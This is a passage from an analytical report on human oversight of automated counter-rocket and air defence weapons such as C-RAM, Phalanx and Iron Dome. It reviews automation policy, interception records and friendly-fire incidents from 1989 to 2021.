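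Sparrow and Henschke used this research to criticise Scharre's optimism about teams of people and machines. Scharre had called such teams "centaurs" because the person leads, as a centaur's human head directs its horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke proposed the minotaur instead, which has a bull's head on a human body. They argued that if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine, the machine is effectively in charge. They suspected this was true of both the Phalanx and C-RAM.

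This was only a suspicion, and they offered no evidence about C-RAM crews. They also dated the system's start about five years too late. The experiment they relied on differs from the situation in a C-RAM control room. Its participants had accurate instruments and neglected them, whereas a C-RAM operator may have nothing better to consult than the machine's own picture. Training people to be less trusting would help with neglected instruments but would do little for an operator who has nothing else to check.

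Sparrow and Henschke also argued against overruling machines for a reason other than bias. Once a machine performs well enough and has more information than the person, overruling it puts lives at risk. This applies to C-RAM, because an operator who refuses a sound engagement lets a bomb fall on the base. Going along with the machine is usually the right decision, so an operator who has never refused may be approving engagements without checking them, or may never have faced a case that called for refusal. Sparrow and Henschke even expected armies to put machines in charge partly to avoid fratricide.

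They also conceded that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated and depends on who counts as part of the team. The soldier at the button may just follow the machine's recommendation, but the soldier's superiors decided which area the gun defends and whether it may fire without approval. If the team includes them, people are still in charge. This is a fair answer to the question of who commands the gun, but it is less useful to a pilot on approach, who needs someone to notice the error in the next few seconds.

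Scharre had already warned in 2016 that too much trust in automation would leave a human "in the loop in name only". He recommended training that makes operators exercise judgment and a culture in which they feel responsible for what the weapon does.

By that standard, C-RAM's early years were mixed. Lennox told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that after the first units had left for Iraq, nobody had worked out who would go next or how to train them. McIntire's force included about 200 sailors, who came individually from about 190 places. Shank recalled young sergeants at remote bases leading seven or eight soldiers and doing work that the Army normally gives to lieutenants and captains. But McIntire remembered the sailors as eager to know "what was behind the button", the attitude Scharre wanted.

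The best evidence would be a count of how often operators refused an engagement that the software had recommended, and how often they were right to refuse. The programme's team reviewed every engagement, so it may well have had the data for such a count. The figures would still need careful interpretation, because as false alarms became rarer in Iraq, operators had fewer reasons to refuse and so less practice in doing it.

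### A smaller human role that has come to seem normal

Bode and Watts criticised air defence more broadly. They collected public information on the automated functions of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have used. They also examined four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argued that over several decades operators had gone from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them, which left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

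Bode and Watts believe this became a standard through use, as armies fielded one system after another with a smaller human role and came to regard that role as appropriate. No government announced the standard, and Bode and Watts call it an unspoken norm. They fear it will undermine the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control".

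Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. The operator must also understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. Finally, there must be a way to abort the attack. Training could enable a C-RAM operator to meet the first condition, but with four seconds for the check, the other two look out of reach unless the operator was already following the aircraft. Bode and Watts regarded training as necessary but "not a panacea", so they had less faith in Scharre's remedy than he did.

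The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in a 2020 document quoted by Bode and Watts that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight limits and in relatively controlled environments, that they aim at munitions and not at people, and that a person can override them. This is a good answer to worries about whom the weapon attacks, but a weaker one to worries about who else might be in the line of fire, because the sky over a busy airfield is not a very controlled environment.

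Bode and Watts's evidence is weaker for guns than for missiles. The four systems whose failures they studied all fire missiles at aircraft, and problems identifying the target were a large part of those failures. They also acknowledged that armies don't publish their rules of engagement, so a weapon may have an automatic mode that its operators seldom use.

C-RAM's history runs against the trend they describe. When the Army adapted the Navy's automatic gun for use on land, it had a person approve each engagement. Scharre linked that caution to the Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003, which were recent when the Army designed C-RAM. So an army can give people a larger role again after an accident, at least where the danger to its own aircraft is obvious.

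Michael Carey took a different view in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion article. He argued that a person who approves machine-chosen targets within seconds only adds a human signature to the machine's decision, without exercising judgment. He would place responsibility on choices that commanders can make slowly, such as which program a weapon runs and where and when it may act. On warships with the Aegis combat system, he noted, the commander already chooses among preset programs rather than approving every interception.

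Carey was writing mainly about attack drones in Ukraine, which lose contact with their operators because of jamming. That problem hardly affects a gun on the same base as its crew, but the shortage of time does. For C-RAM, the slow choices would include how wide to make the blocked sectors, which parts of the base to defend and when to allow automatic mode. A commander could weigh these hours before an attack and answer for them afterwards. But no decision made in advance can account for a helicopter that has just taken off without appearing on the display, so only someone who knows about it at that moment can stop the shot.

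### What US policy requires

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot from a weapon like C-RAM. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from January 2023. As ARI summarised its definitions, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and semi-autonomous if a person has to select the targets. C-RAM is semi-autonomous while an operator approves each target, but in a mode that needed no approval it would be an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

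The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify how much time that judgment should take. It also calls for realistic testing, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand and use to switch functions on and off.

The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, once before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or mass attacks, if they target objects and not people. Land-based Phalanx fits this description closely. The requirement for a person to approve each engagement therefore seems to come from C-RAM's own doctrine and procedures, so the Army could probably relax it without breaking the directive.

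The directive was due to change in 2026. A presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. In late July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update to the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the new version had presumably not appeared by then. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

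The Pentagon has already changed its doctrine on how commanders choose targets, which is separate from the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the same Bloomberg report, says the doctrine approved in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the new directive followed the targeting doctrine, C-RAM would become more unusual in requiring a person's approval before each engagement. But the existing directive already lets the Army choose whether to require that approval, and the danger to its own aircraft is a reason to keep doing so.

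## The service record of Land-based Phalanx and Iron Dome

Land-based Phalanx first shot down a projectile in combat in March 2006, ten months after the gun reached Iraq. According to Bloodsworth, no Phalanx had done this before, on land or at sea. The gun was a 1970s design, and the shipboard version had already caused several accidents.

### Many alarms and few guns in Iraq

The alarms spread much faster than the guns. In 2006 the Pentagon test office's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* reported that seven bases in Iraq had warning equipment, and one of them also had guns. By March 2009 there were 15 bases with alarms and 3 with guns, and Bloodsworth's 2010 briefing gave the same figures. McIntire told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that his force covered 17 bases at once.

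Guns were scarce because the programme was taking them off ships, or diverting them before the Navy could install them. Lennox told the panel that the guns went first to large bases under frequent attack, such as Balad and the Victory base in Baghdad. Other bases relied on linked radars and loudspeakers. In 2009, therefore, C-RAM's shells could endanger aircraft at only three bases, but one was the air base at Balad.

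McIntire recalled that it took hard work to make the different radars agree and eliminate the early false alarms. Splitting the work between the services also caused trouble. The Navy initially ran one gun site and the Army another. The sailors maintained their gun well but had difficulty with the command software and the Army's supply system, while the soldiers managed the command side better but struggled to maintain a naval gun.

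The corps headquarters then created joint batteries, in which the senior sailor acted as deputy to an Army captain. McIntire called this the turning point and said interceptions and warnings both improved, though he gave no figures. The change probably also made friendly aircraft safer, because a crew that understood only the gun or only the command software would have found it harder to notice a fault in the link between them.

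Crews could also move the guns. After British forces left Basra in southern Iraq, attackers fired 122 mm rockets at the Americans there every Thursday evening for five weeks, from at least 15 kilometres away. Shank told the panel that the corps sent guns after American soldiers were killed, and that the first successful engagement came within 48 hours. The U.S. Army's *Base defense a joint effort* describes a mixed Army and Navy crew test-firing at Basra early one October morning. A hurried move can endanger aircraft, because the crew must remeasure the position and orientation of every gun and radar at the new site.

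Bloodsworth's flow charts show how the programme reviewed every attack. Staff in Alabama first decided whether it was a "critical event" and, if so, called in the forensic team. By 2010 a review could lead to changes in the crews' tactics as well as the equipment. The charts begin with an attack on a base, so it is unclear whether a burst fired at a false alarm, or a pilot's report of shells passing nearby, would have started the same process.

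### What the interception counts can show

Rider reported that C-RAM made its 100th interception in late March 2008, about two years after the first, an average of roughly one a week. It had given more than 1,500 local warnings since July 2005. KBR, a contractor that supports the system, later claimed more than 6,600 warnings and more than 300 interceptions but did not date the totals.

Dividing interceptions by warnings gives about 7 per cent for the first pair of figures and 5 per cent for the second. Neither is a success rate, because most of the bases that received warnings had no gun, and a gun does not fire at projectiles that will land outside the area it defends. A single warning may also cover several rockets.

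At the other extreme, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2012) states that C-RAM could shoot down 70 to 80 per cent of the rockets and mortar shells fired within range of its gun. This figure deserves little trust because the article cites no data and dates the first C-RAM in Iraq to late 2006, several months after the first interception.

In the attack on Kabul airport in August 2021, C-RAM destroyed one of five rockets. According to Defense Daily, three of the others landed outside the airfield and one landed inside without endangering anyone, so the system's success rate in this attack depends heavily on which rockets are counted.

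C-RAM stopped one of the five rockets, or 20 per cent. Leaving out the three that landed outside the area it defends, which it isn't meant to fire at, raises the rate to 50 per cent. The fifth rocket may also have been heading for a harmless spot, in which case C-RAM stopped the only rocket it should have, a rate of 100 per cent. Major General Hank Taylor told reporters that C-RAM "did work", but his account doesn't establish whether the gun wasn't meant to fire at the fifth rocket, fired and missed, or was prevented from firing.

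Kabul was also a severe test for the safeguards, because the gun was defending an airport during an airlift. Shank told the panel that Massachusetts National Guard soldiers kept the guns running until only five aircraft were left to depart. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said that taking the guns apart would have been slow, so the troops kept them running until the last minute and then disabled them. There is no public report that C-RAM endangered any of the departing aircraft. In its account, the Pentagon didn't mention whether any were in the air nearby when the gun fired.

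### Engagements stopped to protect aircraft

The programme director mentioned the automatically aborted engagements to Rider immediately after giving the totals for interceptions and warnings. He didn't say how many engagements were aborted or what happened to the incoming rounds.

Some incoming rounds in closed sectors presumably landed, unless a second gun engaged them or the aircraft moved clear in time. No public document links any particular impact or casualty to a sector closed for an aircraft.

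The US Army's budget request of February 2015 describes a software upgrade for Land-based Phalanx, costing about $20.7 million, that followed an urgent request from US forces in Afghanistan in April 2014. The upgrade was meant to let the gun engage all rockets, shells and mortar bombs within its range and so reduce the number that hit the bases. Until then, the gun had evidently been unable to engage some of those within range. The Army didn't explain why. Closed sectors could have been the cause, but so could projectiles that were too fast for the old software or too many arriving at once.

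The Army also asked for about $4.4 million to automate the "dynamic clearance of unplanned fires", a quick check that the sky is clear before someone shoots at a target that nobody had planned for. It wrote that automation would allow safe engagements that were impossible with "current, manual procedures", which suggests that people checking the airspace by hand were sometimes too slow.

This second request may have had little to do with the Phalanx gun. The Army planned to test the function together with its field artillery software, which suggests that it was mainly thinking of howitzers and mortars firing back at the attackers. Shells from these weapons also climb through airspace that friendly aircraft use, but their crews can wait a minute for clearance and still hit the launch site. A Phalanx crew has only seconds, so if manual clearance was too slow for the artillery, it would be far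 too slow for Phalanx. This supports letting software close the sectors.

### No known hit on an aircraft

There appears to be no public record of C-RAM hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft, or of a near miss. This does not prove that neither has happened. The loss of an aircraft with people on board would be hard to conceal for long, but a burst that passed 100 metres behind a drone could easily remain classified.

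Even if no aircraft has been hit, the small number of engagements limits what follows. Suppose the gun has fired 300 bursts, roughly the number of interceptions that KBR claimed. If each burst had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting an aircraft, the chance of getting through all 300 without a hit would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

By the usual statistical standard, 300 bursts without a hit would rule out only a risk higher than about 1 in 100 per burst. Including bursts that missed their targets would raise the total above 300 and lower that limit somewhat.

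Most bursts probably took place with no aircraft near the line of fire, so they didn't test the safeguards. If an aircraft was close on one occasion in ten, only 30 bursts tested them. A clean record over 30 bursts is compatible with a risk of nearly 1 in 10 per burst. The true risk may well be far smaller, since the Army kept using the gun at busy airfields for years, but the published numbers aren't enough to show that.

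Calculating a proper friendly-fire rate would require three figures that the programme has not released: the number of engagements, including bursts that missed; the number of shots that the software blocked or an operator refused; and the number of aircraft flying nearby during each attack. Blocked and refused shots matter because a system that often holds its fire when aircraft are nearby is being tested often. The aircraft count matters because, at a base where flying stopped as soon as the alarm sounded, the gun could have a perfect record even if the blocked sectors had never protected anyone.

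### From mortar bombs to drones

Smith (2022) reported in *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission* that National Guard crews at Al Asad, an air base in western Iraq, shot down two drones on the morning of 5 June 2021, the first drones a C-RAM had shot down outside training.

During ten weeks of training in Oklahoma, instructors taught the crews how to respond to a drone but told them an attack was unlikely. The crews practised on a small drone. From May onwards, Al Asad was attacked by larger, fixed-wing drones that exploded on impact, and one sergeant recalled doubts about whether the gun could hit them.

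Smith's article also gives a rare account of the crews' routine. Two soldiers sat at each gun in 12-hour shifts, and one soldier put the total at more than 2,500 hours over nine months. They passed the time with knitting and crosswords, and one described himself as the gun's babysitter. About 40 attacks took place during the deployment, so even a crew at a frequently attacked base got little real practice. The order "Prepare to engage" reached the second gun by radio, which suggests that people elsewhere on the base made the decision and any check for friendly aircraft.

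Attack drones make that check harder because, like friendly drones and unlike mortar bombs, they fly level and can turn. They may also be the same size as friendly drones. In a Modern War Institute article about defending bases in Iraq and Syria between August 2023 and April 2024, two battalion commanders, Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler, compared the attackers' drones to two American types, the ScanEagle and the Shadow. Bloodsworth's diagram of C-RAM shows both types as sources of information for the network.

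Crews get more time against drones. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, an invented but plausible speed for a small propeller aircraft, takes 20 seconds to cover the last kilometre. Ferguson and Lemler put the gun's useful range at about one kilometre. Some larger drones appeared on radar several minutes before they arrived, but others stayed hidden behind hills or among the air traffic around an airfield until they were seconds away. Places with many friendly aircraft are harder to defend because they have both more blocked sectors and more traffic for a drone to hide in.

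People in the operations centre used a track's bearing, altitude, range and speed to tell an attack drone from a bird, a balloon or a friendly aircraft. A team of nine or more watched the radars, cleared the airspace and alerted the base. In early versions of the software, an operator needed up to 14 mouse clicks to investigate a track and use a weapon against it. Ferguson and Lemler also warned that soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles who relied on eyesight were more likely to hit a friendly aircraft, especially near airfields.

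In one reported case, a safety setting demonstrably let attacks through, though it involved small anti-drone missiles and not the Phalanx gun. For several months, some missiles destroyed themselves or did not launch because the target had come too close to the base. The software's designers had added this limit as a precaution, and the commanders didn't know about it. Once engineers had explained it, commanders could relax the limit case by case, and the share of drones shot down rose sharply. The limit concerned distance from the base, so the case is not direct evidence about aircraft sectors. But a commander who doesn't know that a limit exists can't weigh its drawbacks, and the same would be true of one who doesn't know how wide a blocked sector is.

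Responsibility for drones is also divided. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's panel discussion *Combat Proven Integrated Air and Missile Defense* (2023), Lieutenant General Gregory Guillot, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that C-RAM now had "a valid role" against drones. Base commanders dealt with the smallest drones and the regional air commander with crewed aircraft. Both had some responsibility for the drones in between, which Guillot called probably the toughest challenge. He wanted better information sharing so that a fighter wouldn't go after a drone that a base could shoot down itself. He was presumably concerned about waste, but without coordination the fighter may also chase the drone into the gun's line of fire.

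Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack*, citing defence officials, credited the C-RAM at the US Embassy in Baghdad with protecting the embassy from drones flown by Iranian-backed groups in March 2026. United24 Media's *US Army C-RAM Air Defenses Neutralize Iranian-Backed Drone Attack on US Embassy* repeated the story, so it isn't independent confirmation. The coverage praises the gun for quick reactions and precision in a dense city but gives no figures for judging the danger to other aircraft.

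### How Iron Dome chooses its targets

Iron Dome, Israel's counter-rocket system, has had to tell friendly drones from hostile ones on a much larger scale. It fires guided missiles called Tamirs. In 2004, the Americans thought missiles would take too long to obtain. Lennox told the 2021 panel that Iron Dome had still been in development, while the Phalanx gun already existed.

Iron Dome's software predicts where each rocket will land, and the system normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. C-RAM follows a similar rule, but Iron Dome protects towns across a whole region, with much more empty land between them. The rule saves expensive missiles and reduces the danger to aircraft, since each rocket left alone means at least one fewer interceptor in the sky.

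The rule makes the success rate harder to interpret, as it did at Kabul. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that militants launched 4,070 rockets in the first 10 days of the 11-day conflict between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, or about 400 a day, compared with about 90 a day in the 2014 war. Of the rockets launched in those 10 days, 610 fell inside Gaza. The Israeli military quoted a 90 per cent success rate but didn't state how many rockets it had intercepted, and such rates normally exclude the rockets that Iron Dome ignored on purpose.

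According to Israeli reports on the friendly-fire incidents, operators can choose to fire at something that looks like a hostile aircraft and can order a missile to destroy itself in flight. The reports do not make clear whether a person also approves every missile when dozens of rockets arrive together.

Israel protects civil flights mostly by keeping them away from the fighting. In May 2021 it diverted arrivals from Ben Gurion, its main airport near Tel Aviv, to Ramon in the far south. A country can tolerate such diversions for a few days, but its own fighters and drones have to stay because they are taking part in the fighting.

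### The Israeli drone and the F-15

On 25 May 2021, a few days after the ceasefire, the Israeli military admitted that Iron Dome had hit one of its own drones. The Jerusalem Post reported the announcement in *Iron Dome shot down IDF drone during recent operation*. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021) identified the drone as a Skylark, a small, hand-launched reconnaissance model. The military added only that it was investigating.

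The Jewish Press (2021), citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan 11, reported that the artillery corps was flying the drone and that its operator had not coordinated the flight with the air force, which runs the Iron Dome batteries. Someone asked about the drone and got no answer, and the battery's operators then decided to fire. A preliminary investigation concluded that they had followed their procedures. An unnamed source told Kan 11 that once the query went unanswered, it was "inevitable" that the battery would shoot down a drone approaching Israel from Gaza.

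If this account is right, the human check took place as intended and the drone was still lost. Someone had tried to get information from outside the battery's own display, the sort of independent source a C-RAM operator would want, but nobody replied and the crew took the silence as a sign that the drone was hostile. This may be a sensible policy for small drones, since letting a hostile one through could kill people and shooting down a friendly one destroys only equipment. It would, however, be very dangerous for a helicopter with a broken radio.

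The timing may also have played a part. Iron Dome intercepted its first hostile drone in the same 11 days of fighting, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF defends use of Iron Dome after walking back claim*. So the crews were learning to shoot at drones in combat while friendly ones were flying over the same small territory. The C-RAM crews at Al Asad would begin learning the same task a few weeks later.

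In the other known incident of May 2021, an Iron Dome missile nearly hit a crewed Israeli fighter. Shoval (2021), in *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*, reported that the missile flew towards the aircraft "after mistaking it for a target". The operators on the ground noticed the error and ordered the missile to destroy itself seconds before it would have hit.

Shoval's account does not make clear where the mistake arose. The battery may have classified the F-15 as hostile before launch, or it may have fired at a real rocket and the missile then picked up the F-15 instead. In the second case, no check before launch could have prevented the mistake, because the crew would have been right to approve the shot. In either case, people who kept watching after launch saved the aircraft. This is an example of Scharre's human fail-safe, which here required a weapon that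 can receive commands in flight. A 20 mm shell cannot.

Comparing Iron Dome's two known incidents in 11 days with C-RAM's apparently clean record over about two decades is unfair to Iron Dome. Iron Dome was facing hundreds of rockets a day, and its missiles fly much farther than C-RAM's 20 mm shells and steer themselves towards a target. It also operates where the national press can see it, whereas C-RAM's engagements took place on closed military bases.

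Misidentified drones remained a problem after 2021. In a later incident near Sderot, a town beside Gaza, Iron Dome fired two missiles and the military announced that it had intercepted a drone. The Times of Israel reported that the military then withdrew the claim, and it was unclear whether there had been anything to intercept. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli military downs drone over Gaza Strip* reported that the military had admitted Iron Dome fired at a misidentified Israeli aircraft, though this may have been a separate case.

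Israel lost more drones to its own air defences during the fighting with Hezbollah on its northern border. *Iron Dome's new nemesis*, an article reposted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, describes how the artillery corps launched another Skylark to scout near the border and the air defences mistook it for a Hezbollah drone. An Iron Dome missile destroyed it within seconds. Senior officers said that such errors had already brought down several of the unit's drones. The unit and the type of drone were the same as in 2021, so coordination between the artillery corps and the air force had evidently not been fixed, or had broken down again under the pressure of a new front. The military had not published a full count of these incidents.

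## Accidents with the shipboard Phalanx gun, 1989 to 1996

Shipboard Phalanx guns hit friendly ships twice and a friendly aircraft once between 1989 and 1996. During an exercise in 1989, the gun on USS El Paso killed an officer on another American ship. In 1991 the gun on USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. During an exercise in 1996, the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American attack aircraft.

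### How automatic mode chooses a target

A single Phalanx mount does jobs that warships usually divide among several systems. The U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists them, from searching for and evaluating threats to assessing the kill and ceasing fire. The gun's computer does all of them in automatic mode, but in manual mode it stops at recommending fire, and an operator must then fire the gun.

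The list doesn't include identifying the target as friend or foe. The exact criteria for a threat aren't public, but the gun's radar measures an object's position and movement, so the computer presumably classifies it by its speed and whether it is heading for the ship. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could plausibly meet those criteria. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* includes a video of a Phalanx on USS Germantown following a Harrier jet during a test. The crew therefore has to make sure no friendly aircraft is nearby before switching the gun to automatic.

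Missiles leave the gun very little time to react. The reference site NavWeaps gives the gun a maximum effective range of about 1,490 metres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses in about five seconds. An Associated Press report, printed in The Virginian-Pilot as *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996), put the gun's fastest reaction at two seconds after detecting a target.

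The 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf showed the danger of relying on manual mode, though that may not have been the only problem. Missiles from an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 of the crew, and the Phalanx never fired. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said the gun was in manual mode and he couldn't switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. Sources quoted in the newspaper's *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said the gun's radar should still have tracked the missile and sounded an alarm, but Brindel said he received no such warning.

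### USS El Paso, 1989

On 11 October 1989 the cargo ship El Paso was firing its Phalanx at a target drone in a routine exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Shells or fragments from the gun hit two sailors on the assault ship Iwo Jima, which was taking part in the same exercise. Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the Iwo Jima's navigator, died, and the other sailor survived.

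The Navy didn't say in its first statement whether the gun was in manual or automatic mode, and no investigation report appears to be public. A widely repeated account, which seems to have no official source, is that the gun hit the drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. If that is right, the gun was probably in automatic mode, and the fault lay in how it assessed the kill and determined when to cease fire. A radar may still track a large piece of falling wreckage as an approaching target.

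A falling target is also dangerous because the gun lowers its aim to follow it. Suppose the drone was 1,500 metres away and 300 metres up. The gun would be pointing about 11 degrees above the horizon, and its shells would pass well over any ship directly below the drone. By the time the wreckage had fallen to 30 metres, the angle would be only about 1 degree, and shells that missed would come down in the sea not far beyond, where another ship might be.

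Those shells remain dangerous long after they have passed the target. NavWeaps lists a maximum range of about 5,500 metres for one version of the naval round, nearly four times the gun's effective range. Unlike the land version's shell, the naval round doesn't self-destruct in flight. A stray shell can therefore kill someone on a ship that is beyond the gun's effective range.

C-RAM's "do not engage" sectors would not have protected the Iwo Jima, because the software creates them only around aircraft. Protecting a ship in the same way would be easier, since ships are slow. A hypothetical ship 200 metres long, 4,000 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second would need a margin of 350 metres on each side: 100 for half its length, perhaps 100 for tracking error, and 150 for its movement during the ten seconds allowed here for old data and the shell's flight. That is about 5 degrees on each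 side, so the blocked sector would be 10 degrees wide, compared with 28 degrees for the aircraft in the earlier example. In an exercise, the crew could have blocked a much wider sector at no risk, because no real missile was coming.

Whether approval of each shot would have saved Kirtley depends on which burst hit him. If it was a second burst at falling wreckage, an operator who had to approve it separately could have seen that the drone was already coming down and refused. Scharre's circuit breaker is meant to stop this sort of repeated error. If the first burst did the damage, the operator would have had to know that the Iwo Jima was in or near the line of fire. The ship's position should have been easier to know than an aircraft's, since the ship was part of the exercise and moved slowly. But the exercise planners had the same information and more time to use it.

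The same problem can arise on land now that C-RAM also shoots at drones. A gun firing at a mortar bomb usually points well above the horizon, but a drone may fly low enough to have a control tower, a parked aircraft or a barracks behind it. A sector that follows aircraft in flight would protect none of these, so a crew would need fixed sectors as well. The "programmable" sectors on Martin's list may have been meant for this.

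In November 1989 the Navy suspended normal operations to review its safety procedures after a run of accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Stands Down to Study Its Accidents* counts the accidents from 11 October, the day of the El Paso shooting. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Navy's top officer, told reporters that the accidents had "no common thread", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Suspends Operations to Review Safety*. Eugene Carroll, a retired admiral, thought overworked crews might connect them. The review covered the whole service, from pilots to shore bases, and neither man discussed the Phalanx.

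### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett hit the Missouri with 20 mm shells while the Missouri was bombarding Iraqi positions. The main official account is a short passage in the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of an investigation into soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium. The Missouri had fired chaff, reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. According to this account, the gun malfunctioned "for some reason" and fired a quick burst at the chaff.

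The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had hit the ship. All but one bounced off, leaving dents, because they had lost most of their energy. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt. The Missouri was two to three miles away, at least twice the gun's effective range but probably still within reach of its shells, which fits the light damage.

The official account places the friendly-fire burst during a real missile attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* instead puts the Silkworm attack before dawn and the burst in the afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up ashore, and warned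 that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri fired chaff, which fell between itself and the USS Jarrett, and the Jarrett's gun, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff.

The War Zone's version is more detailed and explains how the chaff came to be between the ships, but it doesn't clearly identify its source for this part. The official passage relies at least partly on an officer from the ship that was hit and is mainly about what the shells were made of. If The War Zone is right, there was no missile, and the gun fired because people on other ships had reacted to a false alarm.

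It is also unclear whether the gun malfunctioned. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind and shouldn't look much like a missile, so a gun that fires at one may well have a fault. But a freshly launched bundle moves quickly, and from the Jarrett's position it may have appeared to be coming closer. The Missouri's crew switched that ship's four Phalanx guns to automatic during the morning attack. The guns didn't fire, even though the Missouri was also launching countermeasures then, possibly because its chaff was moving away from them. If so, the Jarrett's gun may have followed its program correctly in a situation the programmers hadn't foreseen.

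A blocked sector around the Missouri would have stopped the burst if the ship was directly behind the chaff, as it seems to have been. The land version's self-destructing shells would probably also have prevented the damage, provided they exploded within the first three kilometres. A blocked sector around tracked aircraft would have made no difference, because no aircraft was involved.

Requiring an operator to approve each shot would have had a good chance of stopping the burst, if the fault was in choosing the target and not in the firing circuit. The operator on the Jarrett would have needed to know that the Missouri was launching chaff and roughly where it was. The gun's radar did not provide either fact, but the crew could have learned both by radio or by looking. If the chaff was drifting, the operator could also have waited to see whether it came closer. But the other ships had just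 warned of a missile, and an operator who expects one and has five seconds to save the ship may well approve the first target that appears.

The Jarrett's crew were presumably "on the loop" and able to switch the gun off, but the burst was too quick for that to help the Missouri.

### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, local time, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a gunnery target past the destroyer Yugiri about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, during a multinational exercise. The crew were supposed to identify the jet, then find and shoot at the target behind it. Instead the Phalanx hit the jet, which was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots. The engines caught fire and the hydraulics failed. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot, William Royster, needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the bombardier-navigator, Keith Douglas,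 had only abrasions.

The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) reported that the ship had fired at the target and hit the plane, but the distances suggest that the gun was following the jet itself. US officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, and the unofficial Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres. According to the same database, the gun on the ship's left side fired as the jet approached from the left. The target would still have been well beyond the gun's effective range at that point.

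A Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. This is hard to believe, because the jet would have been too close to the target for live firing to be sensible. At a range of one kilometre, the two would have been less than 6 degrees apart, even when flying straight across the line of fire.

With the longer cable, the crew could have avoided the accident by waiting. The jet was covering about 175 metres per second, so a target 4 kilometres behind it would arrive 23 seconds later. Even if the jet flew directly over the ship, it would spend only about 3 kilometres of its path within the gun's effective range. The target would enter that range after the jet had left it, with a gap of

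(4,000 − 3,000) / 175 ≈ 6 seconds.

During those six seconds, both the jet and the target would have been outside the gun's effective range. When the target came within range, the gun would have been pointing back towards it and away from the jet.

Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault. Investigators later blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake (*HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE*, The Virginian-Pilot, October 1996).

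The published reports don't specify whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. If the officer's order meant switching it to automatic, it would have engaged the first object that met its criteria, which was the jet. If it was in manual, the operator must have fired at the jet on the computer's recommendation. Either way, a person deliberately released the weapon, and a more senior officer was in a position to stop it. Of the three accidents, the Yugiri's is therefore the clearest evidence against relying on human approval. The captain's check added little because he apparently didn't check for himself where the jet was.

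A "do not engage" sector would probably have saved the aircraft. The jet was friendly, the weather was clear, the crew knew it was coming, and it was far enough from the target for radar to tell them apart. Ship's software that tracked the jet and marked it as friendly could have blocked the shot whatever the gunnery officer ordered. The sector would have failed if someone had labelled the jet as the target, or if the crew had switched the safeguard off for the exercise.

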